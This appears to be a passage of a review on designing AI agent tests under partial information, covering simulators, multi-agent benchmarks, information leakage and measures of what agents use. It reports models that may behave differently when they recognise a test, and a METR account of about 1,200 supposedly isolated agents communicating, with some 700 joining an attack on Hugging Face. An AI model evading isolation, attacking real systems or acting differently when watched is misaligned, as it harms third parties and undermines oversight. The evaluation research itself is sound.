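The main reply is that a model can remark that a scenario looks artificial and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. The reasons a model writes down may also not be what determined its choice. The vending runs can't settle whether recognition changes behaviour, because Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the simulation and often behaved well, while Claude Opus 5 behaved badly in runs where the models reportedly recognised it too. Recognition alone therefore doesn't indicate whether a test makes a model look better or worse than it is. To estimate a − b, researchers need to run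 the same model on the same scenario with and without signs of a test, and compare what it does.

### Tests built from real records

Developers can remove signs of a test by building it from records of real use. They take past conversations or decisions, remove private details and give a new model everything up to a chosen point. They then compare its next step with what actually happened or have a grader assess it. The requests look natural because real people wrote them, and if the sample is random, common situations appear as often as they do in practice.

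Such a test uses logs, like tests that replay recorded traffic. Once the new model acts differently from the record, developers have to either stop the test or simulate the rest, and the simulation can bring back signs that the model is being tested.

News Anyway reports that Andon Labs replayed the decision to dismiss Luna's employee on seven leading models. But Luna's main failure came earlier, when it overlooked months of lateness. A replay that begins when someone raises the matter can show whether a model would dismiss the employee, but not whether it would have noticed the lateness without help.

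Records can also improve a simulator. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 vending machines with a demand model based on six months of sales from a real vending company. Across 67 machines and eight later weeks, the model reproduced total sales to within 0.7%. Its errors in weekly sales per machine added up to 47% of actual sales, compared with 56% for repeating each machine's average from the previous four weeks. Within a typical machine, the simulated and real rankings of products had a Spearman correlation of 0.577.

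This check covered sales at fixed reference prices. Shi and colleagues did not validate how customers react to price changes, although setting prices is one of the agent's main tasks. They chose price elasticities between 2.4 and 3.5, here written as positive numbers. If a product costs c to buy and its sales are proportional to p^(−ε), where p is its price and ε its elasticity, its profit is proportional to (p − c)p^(−ε). This is highest at

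p = c · ε / (ε − 1)

This is a good approximation in AutoVend for a product that makes up only a small part of a machine's sales. At an elasticity of 2.4, the best price is about 1.7 times cost, and at 3.5 it is 1.4 times cost. If real customers had an elasticity of only 1.5, the best price would be three times cost. An agent that had learned the simulator's best prices would then charge far too little, even though the simulator had passed its check against real sales.

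AutoVend's customers cannot talk to the agent either, so it could not show whether an agent would be talked into discounts, as Claudius was in Anthropic's office. It did show an agent repeating a mistake it had already corrected. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to distribute more units than the warehouse held, corrected the error, and made the same four requests again five days later, much as Claudius returned to its discount codes. Of the five models tested, only GPT-6.1 Sol earned more than a simple stock-control program, averaging 309,000 yuan to the program's 211,000. No one has run these models on the company's real machines, so it isn't known whether they would rank in the same order there.

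### When the boundary of a test is not real

All these comparisons rely on the simulation being separate from the world. Tests of many agents often also rely on the agents being separate from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that neither was true in a July 2026 incident. According to its August account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated during a test of cyber skills exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

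If agents can communicate, 1,200 runs are not 1,200 independent results. Suppose that the outcomes of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. For estimating an average, n agents then provide only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,200 agents and a ρ of 0.05, this is about 20. METR's figures do not give a value for ρ, but the example shows that even a weak link between agents can make a large test much less informative than it looks.

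Communication between agents can also change what the average measures. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would discover a forbidden shortcut when working alone. Tests of isolated agents would correctly find a rate of 0.1%. But in a group of 1,200, the chance that at least one agent discovers the shortcut is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and that agent could then tell the others. The 0.1% rate would therefore badly underestimate how often the shortcut appears in the group. Conversely, if researchers believed that communicating agents were isolated, they would mistake the group's behaviour for what a single agent would do alone.

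## How are tests under limited sensing and partial information designed?

The designer of a test under partial information decides what each agent sees, how noisy and how old its observations are, what it remembers, what it knows about the other agents, whether agents can exchange messages, and what the scorer sees. Each choice can change what the final score measures.

### The choices in one search task

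Suppose robots A and B start side by side in the middle of a corridor, with ten squares to the left and ten to the right. A parcel is equally likely to be on any of the 20 squares. Both robots can spot it, but only B has an arm, so the search ends when B reaches the parcel. A searches the left side and B the right, and each moves one square per step.

How much the robots need each other depends on how far they can see. These are B's average search times in steps:

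| Range of sight | B alone | With instant messages from A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| 5 squares | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 squares | 5.5 | 5.5 |

At a range of ten, B sees the parcel from the start, so A's messages are useless. A designer who wants to test communication has to keep the range short.

Noise makes each sighting less certain. Suppose a sensor detects a parcel 90% of the time and reports one on an empty square 5% of the time. If the sensor reports a parcel on the square B is looking at, the chance that the parcel is there is only about 49%, because it was unlikely to be on that square before the report. A second report raises the chance to about 94% if the two errors are independent. But if the error comes from a shiny floor tile that always looks like a parcel, a second report adds no information. The designer therefore has to choose how long errors last as well as how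 common they are.

Information can also be out of date. If A's messages take two steps to arrive, B's average search time at a range of two rises from 9.1 to 10.4 steps, because B keeps driving the wrong way. An agent may also rely too much on an old message. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of cooperative tests for language-model agents, describes an agent carrying sand to a warehouse. A teammate had reported space there, but the agent's current observation showed none. The agent attributed the mismatch to "a sync lag", relied on the older message and wasted its turn.

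Without memory, B can't finish the search alone. It turns back at the right-hand end, but one step later it is on a square where its fixed rule is to drive right, so it turns round again and never reaches the left side. In one of the MASBench tasks, four to eight agents collect resources on a map, and each sees only its immediate surroundings. With DeepSeek-v3.2, the average score was 18.6 out of 100 when agents had neither memory nor messages. Memory alone raised it to 50.1, and the best arrangement of messages raised it further to 60.1. Comparing only the lowest and highest scores would make it look as if communication had produced a gain that came mostly from memory.

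If a test penalizes messages, an agent also has to decide when to send one. With a range of two, a report that the parcel is three squares to the left saves B 14 steps, while a report that it is nine squares away saves only two. If the penalty for a message equals that for three steps, A should not report the more distant parcel. But then B can't conclude from A's silence that A has found nothing. Hanabi players face a similar choice because their hints are limited.

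For language models, designers usually count the tokens, or pieces of text, in the messages. Including the text that agents generate while deciding what to send can change which method uses fewer tokens. In the resource game, GPT-5-nano agents that chose whether and to whom to write sent 3,916 tokens of messages per game, while agents that wrote to random teammates sent 5,897. When Chu and colleagues included the text from deciding what to send, the totals were 10,016 tokens for the selective agents and 8,674 for those that wrote to random teammates.

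In the blind-corner example, what one robot can infer from the other's silence depends on the other's policy. A designer therefore has to specify what the agents know about one another's goals, abilities and policies, and which partners they will meet. POSGGym, a software library for partially observable stochastic games, provides environments and reference partners, so different laboratories can test a new agent with the same partners, as long as they don't use those partners to train it.

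If the scorer counts a search as successful when B reaches the parcel within 20 steps, B succeeds for 14 of the 20 parcel positions without A's help. A success therefore doesn't show that the robots shared anything. Recording when A saw the parcel and what it then sent would show whether they did. The scorer usually has more information than any agent, so it must judge each choice by what the robot had observed or been told at the time, and not count driving right as a mistake just because the parcel turned out to be on the left.

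### Comparison conditions

A team that succeeds 60% of the time may be bad at sharing information or bad at using it. To find out which, researchers can run the same agents under four other conditions:

- **Full information:** every agent sees the whole state.
- **Pooled information:** every agent immediately receives everything that any of them has observed, but nothing that none of them has seen.
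- **A single agent with everyone's information:** one program receives all the observations and chooses all the actions.
- **No communication:** the agents keep their separate views and cannot send messages.

Here are invented success rates for two teams that do equally well in the ordinary test:

| Condition | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 98% | 66% |
| Single agent with everyone's information | 88% | 63% |
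| Pooled information | 86% | 61% |
| Separate views with messages (the ordinary test) | 60% | 60% |
| Separate views without messages | 58% | 46% |

Team X's success rate rises by 26 percentage points when the test pools the information for it, so the team is failing to share information, and better messages would help it a great deal. Team Y gains only one point from pooling and still fails a third of the time when it has all the information, so its main problem is reasoning or planning, and better messages would hardly help.

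One way to express this is the share of the possible benefit from communication that a team obtains:

(S_test − S_none) / (S_pooled − S_none)

S is the success rate under each condition. Team X gets 2/28, or about 7%, and Team Y gets 14/15, or about 93%. Full information would be the wrong comparison here because it includes facts that nobody has observed. In the corridor with a range of two, B needs 5.5 steps with full information but 9.1 with pooled information, and A cannot make up the difference by communicating better.

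The single-agent condition reveals where agents fail to choose compatible actions. Two robots with identical information might both decide to search the left side, whereas a single program controlling both could avoid the duplication. In the table, these failures lower each team's score by only one or two points.

These comparisons are easier to interpret for ideal agents than for language models. An ideal team with a shared reward can always ignore extra information, but a language model may do worse with a longer prompt. Removing messages may also remove a chance to reason before acting. Researchers can control for this by having agents write messages in both conditions and discarding them in one. In bargaining, revealing everything also changes the task, because a seller who knows the buyer's limit can demand exactly that price.

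### When one model plays every part

Early simulations of conversation often used a single language model to write both sides. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested what this does to the results. They used Sotopia, a collection of social scenarios in which two characters have private goals, and ran 450 simulations per model in each condition. GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10 how far the characters achieved their goals:

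| Condition | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes both sides | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Two agents that see each other's goals and secrets | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Two agents with private goals | 6.95 | 7.49 |

These rows correspond roughly to a single agent, pooled information and the ordinary test. Showing the agents each other's goals closed 89% of the gap for Mixtral but 34% for GPT-3.5, so missing information explains most of the gap for Mixtral but not for GPT-3.5.

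The pooled condition had a flaw that may have lowered its scores. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, an agent that could see its partner's goal was still told that its own goal was visible only to itself, so it had no reason to expect its partner to act on that goal.

The single writer's high scores also did not show social skill. In a bargaining task, its characters agreed on a sale 94% of the time, while separate agents did so 30% of the time and often walked away. In another task, two strangers had to discover a mutual friend. The single writer introduced the friend's name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. It could name the friend early because it had seen both strangers' lists of friends.

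Training GPT-3.5 on such conversations led its separate agents to reach a deal 93% of the time but barely improved their ability to find mutual friends, because it did not give them the knowledge behind those conversations.

The models in that study are now old, and later work found a different failure. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between customer and seller agents with private instructions and tools. The agents booked rooms, bought cars or arranged supplies, and about 93% of the conversations ended in a completed transaction. Reaching a deal was thus no longer the main obstacle, although these tasks differed from the 2024 ones.

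Agents often slipped into their partner's role. A customer agent, for example, might start proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and domain. The average for reasoning models was 32.8%, and allowing them more reasoning made almost no difference. Requiring a structured response cut the rate to 9%. Checking only for a completed booking would not have revealed the failure, because the customer could still get a room, but on worse terms.

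### Finding the step that fails

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built comparison conditions into a simulated market. Assistant agents represent customers looking for a restaurant or a contractor, and service agents represent the businesses. Assistant agents aren't initially given prices or details such as whether a restaurant has outdoor seating, and service agents aren't given the customer's budget.

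The score depends on both the fit and the price:

U = V × F − P

V is the value of a suitable purchase to the customer, set at twice the average price of the requested items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. If the items cost $10 on average, a suitable meal bought for $9 scores 11, while the same meal at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating scores −9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores.

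In the ordinary condition, assistants wrote their own search queries and worked through pages of results. In the "perfect search" condition, they received the three best-matching businesses and only had to ask questions and choose. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible welfare with perfect search but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Most of these models' loss came from finding suitable businesses rather than talking to them.

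When the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. These results are a practical reason not to treat a language model's score with more information as an upper limit on its score with less.

Assistants also favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. The abstract puts the advantage of a fast response at 10 to 30 times, but the ratio was only 4.5 for GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The bias harms customers only when a better offer comes later, because waiting gains nothing if all the offers are equally good.

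The other MASBench tasks isolate some causes but not others. In the scheduling task, five agents with private calendars must find a 20-minute slot that suits them all. Qwen-Plus succeeded 13.5% of the time in free conversation, 40% with memory, and 63.5% with memory and a structured voting procedure. The memory version also turned each calendar into a list of free times, which could have explained the improvement, so Chu and colleagues tested a version that kept the negotiation history but left the calendars unchanged. It scored 39.5%, so for this model nearly all the gain from memory came from remembering the negotiation. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the history accounted for only about half the gain.

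In the reasoning task, two agents each hold part of the evidence needed to answer a question. One question was which of two authors had won more of certain awards. One agent, Alice, had records of three awards for the first author and none for the second, and it answered before its partner could report that the second had won four. It had treated a fact missing from its texts as false. It answered correctly when the rules required it to ask a question first.

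The best average score on this task was 59 out of 100, again with Qwen-Plus. That score alone does not show how much information the agents failed to share. Of 40 low-scoring cases that Chu and colleagues examined, 16 had incomplete answers and 11 broke the required format. A single agent with all the evidence might make the same mistakes, so testing one would show how much of the loss comes from splitting the evidence.

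*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) splits a building plan among three directors. Each sees one wall of a coloured block structure on a three-by-three grid, and the views overlap only at the corners. A builder sees the current board and the directors' messages but not the plan, and can place or remove one block per turn. *CRAFT* tests 15 models as directors on 20 structures, with 20 turns each, and always uses GPT-4o-mini as the builder.

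Three automatic graders looked for different failures. They examined whether a director's private reasoning identified the right block, whether its public message added something useful, and whether all the messages together were enough for the builder to find a correct move. The progress score combines three measures of how closely the result matches the plan. All the scores below run from 0 to 1:

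| | Seven proprietary models | Eight open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Public messages | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Progress | 0.39 | 0.53 |

On average, the proprietary models reasoned and wrote better but built less. But one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, made the most progress of any model (0.675), just ahead of the small open model Mistral-7B (0.631). Claude Sonnet 4.6, also proprietary, scored 0.285.

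Nath and colleagues attribute the difference to removals. Directors that made good use of their own view more often told the builder to remove blocks. When three directors each spotted a different error, the team spent its turns on corrections. Across the 15 models, the excess of removals accounted for 61% of the variation in progress. This explanation is plausible, but a correlation across 15 models can't establish it.

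Two features of the set-up could explain the result instead. The proprietary models could write 2,000 or 3,000 tokens per response and the open ones only 512, so the same small builder may have had longer and more complicated instructions to follow from the proprietary models. GPT-4o-mini was both the builder and the grader. The joint grade, unlike the individual ones, fell sharply on turns when the builder missed a recommended move, and part of this link may arise because one model misreads the same messages in both roles. Repeating the games with a stronger builder and a different grader would test both explanations.

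### How hidden information leaks into a test

CRAFT also gives its builder help that a real builder would lack. On each turn, a program compares the board with the finished structure and offers up to five moves that bring it closer. Nath and colleagues added this list so that a weak builder would not obscure good directions, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic. The list reveals part of the hidden plan, so a builder that ignored every message and took a listed move would make progress whenever there was one to take. The list usually had at least one move on 85% or more of turns. Comparing CRAFT's results with a run using such a builder would show whether the directors' messages helped at all.

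A simulator's default settings can leak information too. In the Network Attack Simulator (NASim), an agent practises breaking into a computer network. According to the documentation page *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations*, the agent knows the address of every host (machine on the network) "even in partially observable mode", because the addresses appear in its list of possible actions. Including them keeps the number of actions fixed, which suits neural networks with a fixed number of outputs.

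An attacker on a real network may first have to find the machines. If ten machines are spread over 254 possible addresses, an outsider might have to probe most of those addresses, while an agent in NASim starts with the ten in use. Its score therefore measures how well it attacks machines it already knows about, but not whether it could find them. NASim also offers a format in which the agent chooses the address separately, but even that reveals something about the network's size.

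Private information can also leak through shared prompts. In the 2024 conversation study, each separate agent was supposed to know only its own character's private information. But the appendix's example prompt for one character, a software developer, includes the secret that the stranger he is meeting is descended from "a wealthy oil tycoon". It leaves out only the stranger's goal and list of friends. The error may be confined to the printed example. This secret would not help anyone find a mutual friend, but it could change the result of a negotiation over money.

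Names and error messages can reveal just as much. If the corridor program labels its parcel "parcel_left_07", a language model that reads the label doesn't need to search. The same happens if B can try to pick up the parcel from anywhere and the program returns the error "too far: 7 squares". A partner may also give the information away, as simulated customers do when they put every detail in their first message.

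The order of a list can reveal the answer or make a bias look like skill. In Magentic Marketplace, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third of three identical restaurants 57% of the time and the third of three identical contractors 67% of the time. If a test always listed the best business third, this model would appear to pick businesses by quality. Shuffling the list on every run prevents that. SMACv2, a set of battles based on the video game StarCraft, likewise randomises where units start.

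To find leaks, designers can save the exact input each agent receives at every step, including tool lists and error messages, and compare it with a written list of what that agent may know. They should also limit and check what any helper program receives. When Chu and colleagues tested other developers' agent software on their scheduling task, a separate checker decided whether the group had agreed on a time. It could read the public conversation but not the private calendars, so it could not steer the group towards a free slot.

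The questions themselves also need careful checking. For the reasoning task, Chu and colleagues confirmed that the supporting facts were enough to answer each question and that the remaining text was not. Those checks do not show whether one agent's half would be enough. Running each agent alone would test this, but an agent that guesses on a question with two possible answers would still be right about half the time.

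Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them. Zhou and colleagues propose a "simulation card" that states, among other things, how information differs between the agents. They had to read the code of one well-known simulated town to learn how it generated dialogue, and found that an early version used one model to write both sides of a conversation.

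## How can one tell whether a test depends on the information it hides?

A simple check is to train agents that can't see anything and see how well they do. If they succeed, the test doesn't depend on observations at all, so it doesn't depend on the information it hides. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tried this in *SMACv2* on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular set of 14 simulated battles. Each agent controls one army unit, sees only part of the battlefield and has no explicit way to send messages.

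The researchers trained agents whose only inputs were which unit they controlled and how many steps had passed. Such an agent has an observation-blind policy, which follows a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens. Papers often call this kind of policy "open-loop", although it has little in common with the open-loop driving tests described earlier.

The blind agents trained with a method called MAPPO did as well as ordinary agents on several maps. On some others they did worse but still won often. There were only four maps on which no blind agents learned a good policy.

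The blind agents could win because the same units started in the same places every time and the battles varied little. If nothing in a task is random, some fixed sequence of joint actions will do as well as any policy that uses observations. In the parcel search, for example, if the parcel were always seven squares to the left, robot B could drive to it with its sensors off.

A blind agent's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because training may have missed a sequence of actions that works. On one map, blind agents trained with MAPPO learned nothing, while those trained with QMIX did well.

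Ellis and colleagues also hid features from a trained QMIX network's inputs and measured how well the remaining features predicted its estimates of future reward. With only the step number visible, the average error was below 12% of the average estimate on all but one of the maps tested. This is less convincing than a blind win, because a small error can still change which action looks best. If the best action is worth 100 points and the next best 97, an error of 5% is enough to put them in the wrong order.

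### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 draws each team's units at random and varies where they start. It also gives each type of unit its own sight and attack ranges, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all. On these maps, blind agents never learned a good policy, even where ordinary agents won often.

Random starts force agents to look around, but not to rely on each other. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent sees something that another needs, doesn't know and can't infer from its own observation. In SMAC, units could see farther than they could shoot and enemies started nearby, so an agent could usually find a target without help.

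The researchers therefore added a harder version, the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally for the rest of the battle. Every other agent has a probability p of seeing that enemy too, and otherwise the enemy stays invisible to it even at close range. At p = 1 the agents won nearly every battle in some cases, while at p = 0 they struggled to reach even modest win rates.

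At first, changing p made little difference. The game gave each agent a list of possible actions that included attacking an enemy only if it was within range, so the list revealed which enemies the agent could attack. The gap appeared after the researchers removed the list. They also gave the team a sixth unit against five enemies, because equal battles were so hard that choosing targets well hardly mattered. A score that stays the same when information is hidden can mean that the information is leaking or that the agents are failing for another reason.

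### Six measures of what agents use

Tessera and colleagues turned this idea into a set of measurements in February 2026. They trained agents on 37 scenarios with two algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO. During training, each IPPO agent learns to estimate future reward from its own information, while MAPPO estimates it from the whole team's information. With each algorithm, they trained networks with memory and matched networks without it, ten times each. They used only IPPO for the first version of Overcooked because every agent sees everything in that game.

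Most of the measures use mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. That uncertainty is the entropy, H(X), and a vertical bar means "given". Below, O is an agent's current observation, A its action, h its history and τ its record of past observations and actions.

- **Memory gap:** how much more reward agents earn with memory. If J is the average total reward, the gap is J(with memory) − J(without memory). A statistical test on the ten matched pairs checks that the gain is reliable.
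- **History relevance:** how much the past reveals about an agent's action beyond what the current observation reveals, I(h; A | O).
- **Observation relevance:** how much the current observation reveals about the action, I(O; A).
- **Private information flow:** how much agent i's information helps predict agent j's action when j's own information is already known, I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ).
- **Same-moment coupling:** how closely two agents' simultaneous actions are linked beyond what their current observations explain, I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ).
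- **Influence over time:** how much agent i's past helps predict agent j's next action when j's own past is known. This is averaged over the T steps of an episode, (1/T) Σₜ I(τᵢ,ₜ₋₁; Aⱼ,ₜ | τⱼ,ₜ₋₁).

The researchers divide each information measure by the uncertainty about the action before the extra information is known. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a screen shows "left" or "right" with equal probability and then goes blank. One step later, an agent must choose the matching door. Without memory, it sees a blank screen in both cases and succeeds half the time. With memory it always succeeds, so the memory gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Given only the blank screen, the successful agent's choice is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. Its history removes all of that uncertainty:

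I(h; A | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, h) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Observation relevance is zero because the blank screen gives no information about the door. If the cue stays visible, both agents always succeed and the memory gap falls to zero. History relevance also falls to zero because the current observation determines the choice, while observation relevance rises to 1 bit.

With two agents, the measures can be misleading. If both agents saw the cue before it vanished, they choose the same door and their same-moment coupling is 1 bit, even though neither influenced the other.

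Now suppose only A sees the cue. A turns on a lamp for "left" and leaves it off for "right", and B sees the lamp when it chooses. The influence over time is 1 bit at the step when B chooses, because B's past contains no information about the door. But the private information flow is zero. The lamp is part of B's current observation, so A's information adds nothing to a prediction of B's choice, even though the task depends entirely on what A saw.

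The same holds for any team whose members act separately, as in a Dec-POMDP. B's action depends only on B's own information and perhaps its own random draw, so once B's information is fully known, A's can't improve the prediction of that action. The exact private information flow is therefore zero unless the agents share a source of randomness. A positive estimate means the calculation has not fully accounted for what B knew. Such estimates may still tend to be higher when agents hold different information, but they don't measure its flow directly.

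### Which tests needed memory

These are the numbers of scenarios that met each criterion:

| Test suite | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
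| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

SMAX is a faster re-creation of SMAC. In MaBrax, separate agents control parts of one simulated robot's body. The particle environments are small tasks in which agents move around and, in some cases, send messages. In one, a speaker sees the goal and must guide a listener through a narrow message channel. The particle environments were the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria.

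Memory reliably increased reward in 16 of the 37 scenarios. Tessera and colleagues describe these as the scenarios that need memory for high returns, but the result shows only that memory helped these particular agents. Agents without it might still do well. The lack of a gain in a scenario does not show that memory is useless there, because networks with memory can be harder to train. In one original Overcooked kitchen, the median difference was 220 points in favour of the network without memory. Since everything in that kitchen is visible, the difference probably comes from how the networks learned.

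Memory helped on all nine original SMAX maps, including versions of 2s3z and 3s5z, where blind agents had matched ordinary ones in SMAC. Battles may play out differently in the re-creation. Memory may also have helped agents count steps, which would let them follow a fixed sequence without remembering anything they saw. Giving the step number to networks with and without memory would test this.

Two thirds of the old SMAX maps met the private information criterion, as did two thirds of the new ones. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have increased the flow of information between agents as intended. But the three new maps are ordinary SMACv2-style battles, and Ellis and colleagues had created their separate challenge because random teams and starting positions were not enough to make agents depend on what others saw.

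### Overcooked and its second version

In the original *Overcooked* test, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has information about it that the other lacks. Agents from separate training runs still often fail when paired. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked whether these agents fail because they learned incompatible conventions or because a new partner leads them into situations they have never seen.

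Ten times during training, the researchers paired ten agents and saved every tenth state from their games. Each agent then continued training from these states with copies of its usual partner. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they had no chance to agree on conventions.

The average cross-play score rose from 59 to 140 in the kitchen called Counter Circuit and from 96 to 198 in the ring-shaped kitchen. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states caused most of the failures and that *Overcooked* is therefore a poor test of coordination with strangers. But their claim to have nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in every kitchen is too strong. The gap fell from 61 to 8 points in one kitchen, but it was still 44 points in Counter Circuit and 71 in the ring, partly because self-play scores also rose.

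OvercookedV2 limits how far the cooks can see, hides recipe information from some of them and adds randomness. In some kitchens one cook must show the other what to make, and in others the pair must work out a signal during the game. Practising from varied states was no longer enough. Other-play, which discourages arbitrary conventions, sometimes helped, but every method struggled with many of the new kitchens.

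Tessera and colleagues found that one of the five original kitchens met the private information criterion, compared with nine of the eleven in OvercookedV2. This is consistent with the redesign, and they treat the increase as confirmation that their measure works. But the comparison was uneven, because a scenario passed if any agent passed under any training set-up, and OvercookedV2 had four set-ups while the original had two.

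### Evidence from the Markov-property paper

An earlier paper by Tessera and colleagues (2025) raised similar doubts with fewer tests. Its title refers to the Markov property, which holds when the current state contains everything needed to predict what happens next. The paper argues that agents with partial observations often rely on conventions instead of working out the rest of the state.

In the paper's prediction game, agents with no observations and no memory scored 9.23, and ordinary agents without memory scored 9.59. But blind agents failed when they trained with the fixed-rule partners, which began each game at a random point in a cycle of actions.

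The paper also examined three established tests:

- **Hanabi:** Agents used their observations heavily, but those without memory scored almost the same as those with it. Their observations included the entire discard pile, so the game remembered part of the past for them.
- **SMAX:** On a SMACv2-style map, memory helped by a large margin. Observations and memory were still only moderately related to actions, at about 22% and 33% of the maximum possible information.
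- **MaBrax:** Agents without memory did better on average. In some tasks, even agents with no observations and no step number earned a substantial reward.

The MaBrax result shows why scores should be compared with a blind baseline. If blind agents earn 60 points and ordinary agents earn 80, at most 20 of the 80 points come from observation.

The 2025 and 2026 results for MaBrax also differ, although the tasks were the same. In 2026, when training lasted ten times as long, memory reliably helped on one of the five tasks. Whether a test appears to reward memory can therefore depend on how its agents are trained.

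### How far to trust the measurements

Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measures describe the policies they trained, so stronger or weaker algorithms could give different results. In the vanishing-cue task, an agent that never learned to use its memory would have zero memory gap and zero history relevance, even though the task requires memory. This may have happened in Hanabi, where the researchers say their algorithms failed to make good use of memory.

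They also concede that estimates of mutual information are biased when data are limited, especially with long histories or many possible actions. To account for this bias, they shuffle each agent's actions within an episode, repeat the calculation, and count a measure as present only if its original value exceeds the shuffled average.

That standard is easy to meet by chance. If an estimate were noise, equally likely to fall above or below the average, a scenario with four independent training set-ups would have a 94% chance of passing at least once. The actual estimates can't have behaved quite like this, since 13 scenarios failed the test of same-moment coupling. But a stricter threshold, such as the highest 5% of shuffled values, would make a pass more meaningful.

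The networks without memory provide another check because their actions depend only on the current observation, so their true history relevance is zero. Yet in the five original Overcooked kitchens, their average estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, and in four kitchens they were higher than those of the networks with memory. The claim that agents in all 37 scenarios depended on history is therefore doubtful. The finding that memory helped in 16 scenarios is better supported because it also requires a measured gain in reward.

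Changing what agents see is a more direct test than measuring mutual information, because it shows an effect on performance and not just that two things vary together. The researchers added noise to the observations in two of the particle tasks, and performance fell more in the task where observations had seemed more relevant, though two tasks are too few to establish the link.

### The same checks for language-model agents

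For language-model agents, researchers can skip the estimates and change the private information directly. Suppose agent A reads a note that names the left or right door and tells B, who opens one. In an invented test, the team succeeds 90% of the time. A designer could try four changes:

- **Remove the note.** Success should fall to about 50%. If it stays at 80%, something else reveals the door.
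- **Replace it with a note from another run.** Success should again fall to about 50%. This keeps the prompt's length and style the same, so neither can explain the drop.
- **Reverse the note.** If B still opens the door named in the note 90% of the time, the team should succeed only 10% of the time.
- **Give the note to both agents.** This is the pooled-information condition described earlier.

When several agents each hold a different fact, the designer can also swap the facts among them. If the score changes, it depends on which agent holds each fact as well as on whether the team has it. This might happen because one agent speaks first, for example, or has a role that the others trust more.

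An unchanged score is informative only with enough runs. With 100 runs per condition and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. The score may also stay the same because the model fails to use information that the task requires, as a trained agent can fail to use its memory.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built removal checks into a test based on legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each question, they looked for a minimal set of facts that together support the answer. A model checked that the full set was sufficient and that leaving out any one fact left the answer unsupported or unresolved. The software-repair tasks needed a different procedure because a task can have many correct repairs.

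The researchers also confirmed that no agent could answer correctly from its own share of the material, a check that the MASBench reasoning task lacked. They then tested eight models in three conditions:

1. One model receives all the necessary facts.
2. A team receives the same facts, one per agent, and a coordinator questions the agents and decides.
3. The team has the same division of facts, but each agent must find its fact in source documents.

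Splitting the facts lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points, and having to find them lowered it by a further 19.9. The test therefore depends strongly on how the information is presented and who holds it.

The first drop may come partly from limits on how much the team's coordinator can read and write, as well as from poor sharing. A pooled-information condition would separate the two causes. The average drop could also be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions, because Park and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly at least once with all the facts. This excludes questions that both a single model and a team would always fail.

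The best way to communicate also depended on who held the facts. On the legal questions, letting each speaker choose who spoke next scored 3.9 points higher than having everyone speak at once when the whole team knew one of the facts, but 9.8 points lower when the team included an extra member with no fact. A designer who tested only one way of dividing the facts could therefore pick the wrong method for another.

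*Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared coarse and full disclosure in simulated trade, auctions and bargaining, with the rules and models held fixed. The effect of finer disclosure depended heavily on the model. A check showing that one model uses private information therefore has to be repeated for any other model tested. A newer model may also have been trained on the facts the test is meant to hide.

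## Which methods narrow the gap, and what do they cost?

A developer who has found a gap can make the simulator more accurate, train agents to tolerate its errors, or keep improving the agents after release. Some remedies address a single cause, such as synchronising robots, training with more varied partners, or making simulated customers volunteer less information. Other methods work with almost any simulator and differ mainly in how much real data they need and how much they reduce the agent's performance.

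### Fitting a simulator to recordings

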